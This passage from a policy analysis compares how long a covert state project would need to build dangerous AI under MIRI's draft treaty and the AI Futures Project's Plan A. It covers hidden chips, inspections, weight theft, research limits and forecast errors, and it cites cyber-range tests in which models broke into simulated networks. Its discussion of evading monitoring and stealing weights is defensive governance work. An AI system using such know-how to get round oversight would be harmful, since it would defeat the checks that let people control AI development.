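| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

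This timetable is realistic mainly for owners who report their chips or leave sales records. The draft rates satellite images as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips, somewhat useful for 1,000 and useless for 100. A state that hid its chips before the agreement could miss every deadline without anyone knowing.

Once a state raises a suspicion, the formal process is quick. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the agreement's Executive Council calls for an inspection, the state has to open the site within 24 hours. But the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own site. Each country would also face at most 20 such inspections a year, whereas Parshall thinks the United States might need 30,000 building visits a year to find small sites.

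The draft partly addresses this by relying on each country's intelligence agencies. A state with credible evidence could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack the violator's data centres without waiting for the council. This avoids a veto, but other parties may not accept evidence only from the attacker's own intelligence agencies.

A state that wanted to leave the agreement would first have to give 12 months' notice and let others remove or disable its large clusters. The council could also limit annual chip production, so that a state couldn't build up a large stock before leaving. Both rules would lengthen breakout time for a state that withdrew lawfully, but a state that expelled the inspectors would keep its chips.

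None of the draft's 15 articles is devoted to protecting model weights. The drafters considered it infeasible to stop people from using models whose weights were already public. The omission matters more now because private models have since become much more capable.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A but does not predict that it will happen. The plan would also have the United States and China monitor nearly all AI chips, but developers would keep training better models on them. The two countries would set a shared limit on capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would pause when AI reached roughly the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

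Plan A is designed to end. Astral Codex Ten notes that arms control agreements often collapse, so one reason to keep developing AI is for the two countries to get what they want from the deal while it lasts. Another reason is that cheaper chips and better algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous AI on ordinary university hardware, and neither country could then check the other.

The plan focuses more on declared sites than on finding hidden ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote it, estimates that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, he also argues for publishing the methods and activity of research data centres while keeping customers' conversations private. Publishing this information would make violations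 at declared sites easier to spot, but would also help hidden projects.

The plan would protect model weights much better than MIRI's draft would. Connections out of the monitored data centres would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop, so the plan couldn't offer all of this protection on its first day.

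Kokotajlo suggests switches that would let one country disable the other's chips, in addition to the plan to destroy new data centres if the agreement collapses. The aim is to return both sides to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

### The same violator under both designs

The removal procedure can show which controls each design depends on. The following comparison assumes a secret project with 500,000 hidden chips and an endpoint of 10^29 FLOP. It also assumes that MIRI's research ban limits efficiency gains to 1.26-fold a year, or tenfold in a decade, and that Plan A, which publishes research but regulates it, limits them to 1.58-fold a year, or 100-fold in a decade. A Plan A author imagined these as the slower and faster rates for a secret project in a different scenario.

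The inputs here are all illustrative. The state can hide three million chips under either design if the chip search is removed, and efficiency triples every year if the limits on research are removed. Stealing a model saves the state half the compute under MIRI's draft and 90% several years into Plan A, because Plan A permits much more capable models.

| Control removed | Breakout under MIRI's draft | Months lost | Breakout under Plan A | Months lost |
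|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 months | | 55 months | |
| Search for hidden chips | 25 months | 55 | 21 months | 34 |
| Limits on research | 32 months | 48 | 32 months | 23 |
| Weight security | 54 months | 26 | 14 months | 41 |

The chip search ranks first and weight security last under MIRI's draft. Weight security ranks first under Plan A, because the permitted models are so close to the endpoint that stealing one would save most of the work of reaching it. This supports Plan A's emphasis on guarding its data centres and suggests that MIRI's draft could more easily do without such strict protection. But Plan A would also leave more chips to hide. If a state could hide more than five million chips in the absence of a search, the search would rank first under Plan A too.

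If detection takes 24 months and response takes six, the margin with all controls working is 50 months under MIRI's draft and 25 under Plan A. Removing limits on research reduces both margins to two months. Neither design is safe against this violator if regulators can't slow research.

The difference is larger for an open violation, in which a state expels the inspectors and takes over its own data centres. China has about three million H100-equivalents today if it still has a sixth of the world total. Using all of them, it would need 25 months to reach 10^29 FLOP if methods improved slowly, or 15 if efficiency tripled every year. A country with five times as many chips would need five or six months. MIRI's draft could keep these times fairly stable by limiting chip production and research.

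Plan A starts from a world with 200 million chips in 2029. With a sixth of them, China would need less than three months to break out, and this time would keep falling as the permitted models improved and the number of chips grew. Other parties would notice an open violation at once, so the margin depends almost entirely on how fast they respond. It would be more than two months if they could disable the chips within days, but negative if they needed four months to agree on a response.

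| Part of the margin | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Existing models, with little further training allowed | Permitted models improve until they match the best human experts |
| Hidden compute | Find all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Find about 98.5% of existing chips and track all new ones |
| Progress in methods | Ban dangerous research | Publish research, regulate it and rely more on added compute |
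| Detection time | Inspectors, chip monitoring, interviews and national intelligence | Auditors, monitoring equipment, published research and national intelligence |
| Response time | Sanctions first, then sabotage or attack if necessary | Destroy new data centres or disable their chips |
| Breakout in an open violation | 15–25 months with three million chips | Less than three months with 33 million chips |

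MIRI's draft mostly tries to keep breakout time long, while Plan A accepts that it will become short and tries to make the response very fast. MIRI's approach is safer if governments hesitate in a crisis, which they often do. Plan A's approach could work only if each country believed that the other would destroy the data centres, and Forethought gives good reasons to doubt that.

Plan A has an advantage if the aim is to prevent a race. It lets other companies and countries catch up, so neither the United States nor China would have a large lead at the start of a violation. MIRI's draft stops most new training while one country is ahead, so in the short term, the country with the better existing models would need less further progress if it broke the agreement.

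Kokotajlo's team puts the chance of something like Plan A happening at only 5–20%. MIRI's drafters say governments don't yet have the political will for MIRI's agreement. Negotiators are therefore more likely to adopt a few controls from these designs than a whole design, and they would have to recalculate the margin for that smaller set.

### Ranking by certainty, cost or intrusiveness

The best argument for ranking stages by how reliably inspectors can check them is that a long breakout time is of little use if nobody can tell whether the control behind it is working. Research is much harder to measure than compute. The United Nations favours compute partly because inspectors can measure it, for example by counting operations per second or examining memory and the connections between devices.

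MIRI's drafters chose their training limits for a similar reason. They would rather have limited a model's capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They could at least define a limit in FLOP and check whether a data centre had enough computing time to exceed it.

Accounting for each measure's chance of working can reverse a ranking by breakout time. In the example with 10,000 hidden chips, a research ban that works perfectly adds 70 months. If the ban has only a 20% chance of working and otherwise adds nothing, it adds 14 months on average. A chip search that adds 18 months and has a 90% chance of working adds about 16 months on average, so it ranks higher.

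But averages can mislead. If other parties need 30 months to detect and stop a violation, the chip search leaves a breakout time of only 25 months, so it can't protect the agreement without some limit on research. An unreliable research ban may still be worth having, because it offers the only chance of a breakout time longer than 30 months. A government that can't accept those odds should lower the permitted capability or detect violations faster.

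The AI Futures Project has also considered relying more on the stage that is easier to check. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version of the plan that limits compute instead of algorithms, partly because compute limits would be easier to enforce.

The cost of monitoring may be less of an obstacle than uncertainty. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre. At that price, countries could afford to monitor all declared sites without first deciding which matter most. A ranking based only on monitoring costs would leave out the larger losses, which come from limits on how companies can use their chips and from research they have to give up.

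Intrusiveness is a stronger reason to change the ranking, because a control adds no breakout time if a government refuses to allow it. Governments may accept power meters more readily than foreign inspectors who can read their code. MIRI's draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. That may be necessary to get an agreement, but it would give a violator an obvious place to hide forbidden work.

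Some controls offer a lot of protection but require little access. Scher and Thiergart would limit the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips, so that the groups couldn't efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables on site but wouldn't need to see any code. Re-running a sample of the data centre's work could reveal more kinds of cheating, but it would require access to more secret information.

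Countries also have to consider which verification technology is ready. MIRI's drafters expect chips that can reliably report on their own use to take another two to five years to develop. Countries that sign an agreement soon would therefore have to rely more on inspectors at first, and could replace some of them with equipment later.

These considerations are most useful for choosing between sets of controls that all give a positive margin. If fast inspections and moderate chip limits protect an agreement as well as slower inspections and strict chip limits, negotiators can pick the cheaper or less intrusive set. They shouldn't choose a cheap set first and hope its margin is positive. A power meter may be cheap and work perfectly, but it can't detect a project in an undeclared building.

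## How far AI breakout time can be estimated

A set of controls that looks safe on paper can have a negative margin if breakout time is overestimated. Analysts' estimates for Iran's nuclear programme differed by months, mostly because they disagreed about how much work a centrifuge could do. For AI, plausible errors in the inputs can change the estimate by years.

### No significant quantity for AI

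The most serious objection to estimating AI breakout time is that AI has no equivalent of the significant quantity. The IAEA could set that quantity at 25 kg of uranium-235 because several states had already built bombs. Nobody has built a fully self-improving AI, so there is nothing comparable to measure.

Negotiators could instead define the endpoint by what a model can do, as OpenAI does for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets, given only a general goal. After early tests of its Astra model, OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

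Estimates of breakout time can also depend on the test used. GPT-6 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on real software and hardware, the same model solved 39% of the hard challenges and none of the "elite" ones. Breakout time would therefore already have run out if it ended when a model passed AISI's test, but not if it ended when a model solved Irregular's elite challenges.

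Even with a good test, nobody knows how much compute a violator needs to pass it until someone has passed it. The best solution is to choose an endpoint that a developer has already reached, because developers know how much compute they used to train their models. If today's best model took 3 × 10^27 FLOP to train, a project with 500,000 hidden chips could match it in 5.7 months with fixed methods, or 4.6 months if efficiency triples every year. That range is narrow enough to plan around, and the endpoint suits an agreement that rolls AI back below today's level. However, it doesn't establish how much longer the violator would need to build something more dangerous than today's best model.

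For more distant endpoints, a tenfold error in the compute requirement has little effect on breakout time as long as efficiency keeps tripling every year. But if a research ban limits progress to 1.26-fold a year, the same error can shift breakout time by up to ten years. Breakout estimates for an agreement that limits research well therefore depend more heavily on the compute requirement, which nobody knows.

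### Research that speeds up

The breakout formula assumes that methods improve at a constant rate, but METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already raising that rate. If efficiency rises threefold in the first year and ninefold in each later year, the breakout time for a project with 500,000 chips and an endpoint of 10^29 FLOP falls from 32 months to 25.

The reply is that a hidden project has few chips for running AI researchers and testing their ideas. Suggestions for further work on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* include the team's best guess that a tenth of the research compute would make runaway AI progress six times slower, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 3.5 and eight. A phase that took a leading company one year would take the smaller project 3.5 to eight years within that range. With a hundredth of the compute, it would take 12 to 64 years if the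 same factor applied again.

Acceleration also has limits that forecasters can overlook. For example, a developer has to retrain its models before they benefit from most new methods. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added this constraint, which the project's earlier model had left out, and found very fast progress less likely as a result.

### A sudden new method

A jump in efficiency would be harder to allow for than a steady increase. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold. If a method with the same effect appeared on the first day of the 500,000-chip project, breakout time would fall from 2.7 years to 1.1 years. A hundredfold cut would reduce it to less than two months.

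In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic expects researchers to find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A commenter replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so small projects would gain little from it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a similar share to scale-dependent improvements. But their evidence comes from past improvements in language models, and the critic is worried about an entirely different approach.

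The critic would restrict the publication of new methods and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant points out that both governments would then learn of any breakthrough, and either could secretly use it. Nobody in the exchange offers a way to estimate when such a breakthrough might occur. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expresses the belief that its proposal would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but acknowledges that new capabilities or development methods could weaken it.

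### Hidden chips and missing evidence

Uncertainty about the number of hidden chips affects the formula's result almost as much as uncertainty about the compute requirement. It is a less serious objection, though, because inspectors can look for chips and check factory records. MIRI's researcher expects the number of unmonitored chips to fall over time as inspectors find some and others wear out.

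Knowledge about methods, by contrast, gets worse over time when an agreement halts research. The same researcher reports the objection that governments would be "flying blind" about what a secret project could achieve. Suppose that governments know how efficient the best methods are on the day research stops, but can't tell whether a secret team then improves them 1.5-fold or threefold a year. The two possibilities differ by a factor of two after one year, 32 after five years, and about 1,000 after ten.

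Continuing research openly would not guarantee a better estimate. An author at the AI Futures Project, asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecasts, said that it should on average, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". But an agreement that permits some research at least lets governments notice when a forecast was wrong.

### How forecasts have fared

AISI's work on cyberattacks provides an unusually clear record of forecasts and results. AISI measures the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own by how long a human expert would need for them. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then went well beyond both trends.

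Suppose the endpoint for breakout was a model that could complete tasks 16 times as long as today's, which takes four doublings. Breakout would take 32 months by the November estimate and 19 months by the February estimate. Negotiators who had based an agreement on the November estimate would have found three months later that they had 13 months less breakout time than they had planned for.

When AISI tested its February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, yet the next models still broke the trend. A range calculated from past results doesn't cover a change in the pace of progress. Other researchers' estimates were similar and also failed to predict the jump. METR's results implied a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers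 find* reports 5.7 months from Lyptus Research.

The institute also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. A newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts and also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

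AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a much harder range called Zero Energy, which had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

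The models had their safeguards switched off, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into any well-run company. But the experts who built the test misjudged how long it would last, even though they had access to the latest models. The success rate also jumped from zero to 100%, so an inspector tracking it would have had no warning from GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

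Tests tend to become uninformative just when a negotiator needs them. The longest task in the set that AISI used for its doubling times would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks would take eight hours or more. The newest models solved almost all of them, even though AISI capped how much text the models could process. Without the cap, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a limit. According to AISI, raising such caps also changes how fast the leading models appear to improve, so part of a measured trend can come from the choice of cap.

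Forecasts of automated AI research have moved just as quickly. The AI Futures Project predicts when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the changes partly to faster than expected progress on coding tasks. Kokotajlo also now thought that a model would need to handle tasks of about one year, down from three, to reach the milestone.

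The group has also overestimated how fast AI would progress. In August, it judged that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in its earlier scenario, AI 2027. When Lifland made forecasts for that scenario, the group's model put a similar coding milestone in December 2028, but he chose 2030 to allow for unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Because the group has erred in both directions, a negotiator can't correct its forecasts by always shortening or always lengthening them.

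Results also differ between fields. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) revisits ten predictions made in January about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. By mid-August, milestones seemed to be arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. Mathematics was well ahead, but video was roughly on schedule, and there was no sign of an AI that could organise a 100-guest wedding. A breakout time estimated from mathematical or coding tests could therefore be much too short if the endpoint requires dealing with suppliers, laboratories or other people.

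All these forecasts are about leading companies working at full speed. Nobody has a track record of predicting how fast a secret project with a fixed number of chips would progress, and under an agreement, forecasters couldn't check their predictions until inspectors caught such a project.

### Which inputs matter most

Varying one input at a time shows where better information would help. The baseline is a project with 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents running at 40% of peak speed, an endpoint of 10^29 FLOP and efficiency that triples every year. Its breakout time is 2.7 years.

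| Input | Values tried | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in efficiency | 60-fold to 1.26-fold | 1.0 to 6.7 years |
| Hidden chips | 2.8 million to 10,000 | 1.3 to 6.2 years |
| Compute needed | 10^28 to 10^30 FLOP | 0.9 to 4.7 years |
| Work saved by the starting model | 90% to none | 0.9 to 2.7 years |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 60% to 20% | 2.3 to 3.3 years |

These ranges differ in width, so it also helps to change each input by the same factor. Doubling the compute requirement adds seven months to the breakout time, and doubling the number of chips removes seven. Doubling the rate of improvement, from threefold to ninefold a year, removes a year, while halving it adds 18 months. The rate at which methods improve is therefore the most valuable input to measure for a distant endpoint. Using a different method, Plan A similarly traces most of its uncertainty about compute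 limits to the current rate of software progress.

The order of importance changes when the project could reach the endpoint quickly. If the endpoint requires 10^27 FLOP, the same project needs 1.8 months. Doubling the rate of improvement shortens that by only about four days, but doubling the compute requirement lengthens it to 3.3 months. Negotiators who want to roll AI back should focus on finding chips and measuring how much compute was used to train existing models.

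Errors in several inputs can also add up. Breakout time is about two months with the most dangerous values of the first three inputs in the table, and more than 32 years with the safest. A government can't use that range to decide whether three years is enough to find and stop a violation.

### When a ranking survives the errors

A ranking of two designs can be right even when both estimates are badly wrong. In the earlier comparison, a project with 500,000 hidden chips needed 80 months to break out of MIRI's draft agreement and 55 months to break out of Plan A. The calculations differed only in how fast methods improved, which was 1.26-fold a year under MIRI's draft and 1.58-fold under Plan A. The table repeats both calculations with different compute requirements and adds a version in which Plan A's inspectors leave only 100,000 chips hidden.

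| Compute needed | MIRI's draft, 500,000 chips | Plan A, 500,000 chips | Plan A, 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 FLOP | 16 months | 14 months | 40 months |
| 10^29 FLOP | 80 months | 55 months | 94 months |
| 10^30 FLOP | 189 months | 112 months | 154 months |

With equal numbers of hidden chips, MIRI's draft always gives the longer breakout time. Estimates for it range from 16 months to almost 16 years, but an error in the compute requirement cannot change which design gives the longer time, because slower research never helps the violator. An error in the number of chips would not change this either, as long as it applied to both designs.

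The ranking reverses in the version with 100,000 chips. Plan A then leaves fewer hidden chips, which matters more when the endpoint is close, and MIRI's draft makes research slower, which matters more when the endpoint is far away. Plan A therefore gives more time if the endpoint is 10^28 or 10^29 FLOP, and MIRI's draft gives more if it is 10^30. A negotiator who doesn't know the compute requirement to within a factor of ten can't say which design gives more time.

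A ranking by breakout time is reliable when one design is at least as good as the other on every input. If each design is better on a different input, the negotiator has to find the point at which the order changes and judge whether the evidence clearly lies on one side of it. Even a reliable ranking by breakout time could differ from a ranking by margin.

### Ranges and expert judgement

A range is more useful than a single figure if it shows how likely a response is to come in time. Suppose the compute requirement and the number of hidden chips could each be a tenth of the baseline, equal to it, or ten times as large. Methods could improve at half, one or two times the usual rate. That gives 27 combinations. If all are equally likely, the middle estimate is still 2.7 years, but the project finishes in under 30 months in 12 of the 27.

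A government that needs 30 months to detect and stop the project would therefore succeed in 15 of the 27 cases, or 56%. If it needed only eight months, it would succeed in 24, or 89%. A reader given only the single figure of 2.7 years (about 32 months) would have concluded that 30 months was just fast enough.

Equal odds are a convenient assumption, and experts could supply better ones. In a structured exercise, each expert makes a private estimate, explains it to the others, hears their objections and revises it before the organisers combine the results. It is better to ask about each input than about breakout time itself, because two experts may both say "three years" when one expects many hidden chips and slow research and the other expects few hidden chips and fast research. These experts would disagree about which control to strengthen.

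The AI Futures Project's August update shows how much an estimate can depend on one input. In its simplest model, the factor by which AI speeds up coding, minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speed-up today, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up when AI can replace the human engineers. Going from twofold to 20-fold takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

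Estimates differ even on how much AI speeds up work now. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, though it thought its choice of participants had biased the result downwards. Anthropic's employees put it at fourfold in an internal survey. Combined with Kokotajlo's other figures, a current speed-up of 1.2-fold gives a breakout time of 33 months, and a fourfold speed-up gives 13 months. The parties to an agreement could fund a better measurement of the current speed-up before asking experts for forecasts.

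Kokotajlo found it striking that forecasts based on task length, coding speed and company revenue gave him almost the same date. This is some evidence that the date is sound, but he supplied the main guesses for all three forecasts. The authors also acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their colleague Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 to 60% because it seemed too confident. Experts from both sides of an agreement should help make such forecasts, because each government will suspect estimates made only by the other side's experts.

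Even a team that works closely together may disagree about covert projects. According to the suggestions for further work on Plan A, many on the team had different intuitions about such projects while they were writing, and they "continue to have substantial uncertainty". AI Futures Project still published a best guess, but it invited others to improve the estimate and listed questions the team could not settle, such as whether limits on large experiments would slow software progress much.

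Another open question is whether governments could tell early on that model weights are safe from theft. Plan A assumes that the participating countries become confident of this quickly enough to resume development in January 2030. The author says a later date wouldn't harm the plan, but the countries would eventually have to agree on whether theft was possible. The author thinks further work could significantly improve the analysis of covert projects. That seems right for chip counts and the current rate of progress, which researchers can measure, but less so for the compute needed to build something new.

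### A supervised shadow project

A MIRI researcher discusses a more direct test of what a violator could do. International authorities would run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a violator has hidden. If the shadow team progressed faster than expected, governments would know that their breakout estimate was too long.

The researcher has mixed feelings about the shadow team. It resembles the normal practice of hiring people to attack your own security system, but it can also sound like a proposal that "the good guys should chase a ghost off of a cliff", because the team might build the dangerous AI that no secret project was close to building. The researcher adds that if international supervision could make such research safe, governments probably wouldn't need to halt development in the first place. Staying ignorant also seems bad if the halt lasts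 for decades, so the researcher leaves the decision to negotiators.

The estimate would have weaknesses even if the project were safe. Its organisers would have to guess how many chips were hidden. A shadow team might also be less talented or less lucky than the real one, so its slow progress would be only weak evidence of a long breakout time. Any methods the team discovered could leak and shorten the breakout time it was meant to measure.

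A more limited project would avoid some of these dangers. The team could try only to reproduce capabilities that the agreement already permits, using less compute each year. That would measure the rate of efficiency improvement, the input that matters most for distant endpoints. After two years, a team improving efficiency threefold a year would need a ninth of the original compute, while a team improving it 1.5-fold a year would need a little under half. The two rates imply breakout times of 2.7 and 4.9 years for the 500,000-chip project, so the result would be worth having. The team's methods would still be dangerous if someone stole them, so the authorities would have to guard them as closely as model weights.

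### What happens after the clock stops

Breakout time ends when a violator has a dangerous capability, which may be well before the violator can do much with it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a breakout time estimated from test results will often end long before the harm occurs.

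A state or group that has a capable model would still need time to use it, much as Iran would have needed a year or more to turn uranium into a working weapon. How much of this extra time an agreement could count on depends on its aim. In a race between states, a state that builds a superior model still has to put it to use in its armed forces and industry, which could give rivals months or years to catch up. A small group planning a biological attack still has to obtain materials and make them work.

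There may be little extra time for a cyberattack, because a model can carry one out without a government having to reorganise first. Loss of control is the least certain case. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence would reply that a superintelligent system could act without waiting for human organisations to adapt.

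Slow organisations also delay the response, because governments have to interpret an alarm, agree on its meaning and restart an AI programme. A small secret project may adapt faster than they do. A negotiator who adds a year to breakout time for slow adoption should ask whether response time needs a similar addition. Kapoor and colleagues call society's ability to withstand AI's harms the most neglected defence. For misuse, strengthening that ability would directly shorten response time, whichever view of AI progress is correct.

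### Bargaining over the number

A published estimate can become the thing that governments negotiate about, as the Arms Control Association says happened with Iran. Supporters of the 2015 deal presented its 12-month breakout time as a success, while critics attacked it as too short. Both sides judged the deal mainly by this number, which left out the work of building a bomb and Iran's reasons for wanting or not wanting one. American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran already had the technical ability to build a bomb, and limits on centrifuges could not remove that knowledge. The Association wanted to combine the limits with talks on regional security and investment in Iran's economy.

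The temptation would be greater with AI because the inputs are more uncertain. If negotiators assume that efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the agreement appears to gain 2.2 years of breakout time against the 500,000-chip project, even though no one has given up any chips or stopped any experiments. A government that wanted fewer limits would have good reason to sponsor research supporting the lower rate, and its opponents would sponsor research supporting the higher one.

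The Iran deal avoided part of this problem by limiting centrifuges and enriched uranium in its text and leaving analysts to estimate the breakout time. An AI agreement could similarly set limits on chips and training compute, and deadlines for inspections. It could also specify which measurements would trigger a review, such as a new estimate of the rate of improvement, before either side knew the results.

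Even an accurate estimate of breakout time doesn't account for how people will act on it. An essay by Algorism, a project that promotes standards of conduct for people and AI systems, makes this point about Plan A. In the plan's examples of failure, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee and leaders approve systems whose risks they have underestimated. Algorism proposes personal commitments to honesty and responsibility, which would be hard to enforce in a treaty. Joint exercises would be more practical, because officials could rehearse their response to an ambiguous alarm and record how long they took to decide. This would replace some of the guesswork about response time with evidence.
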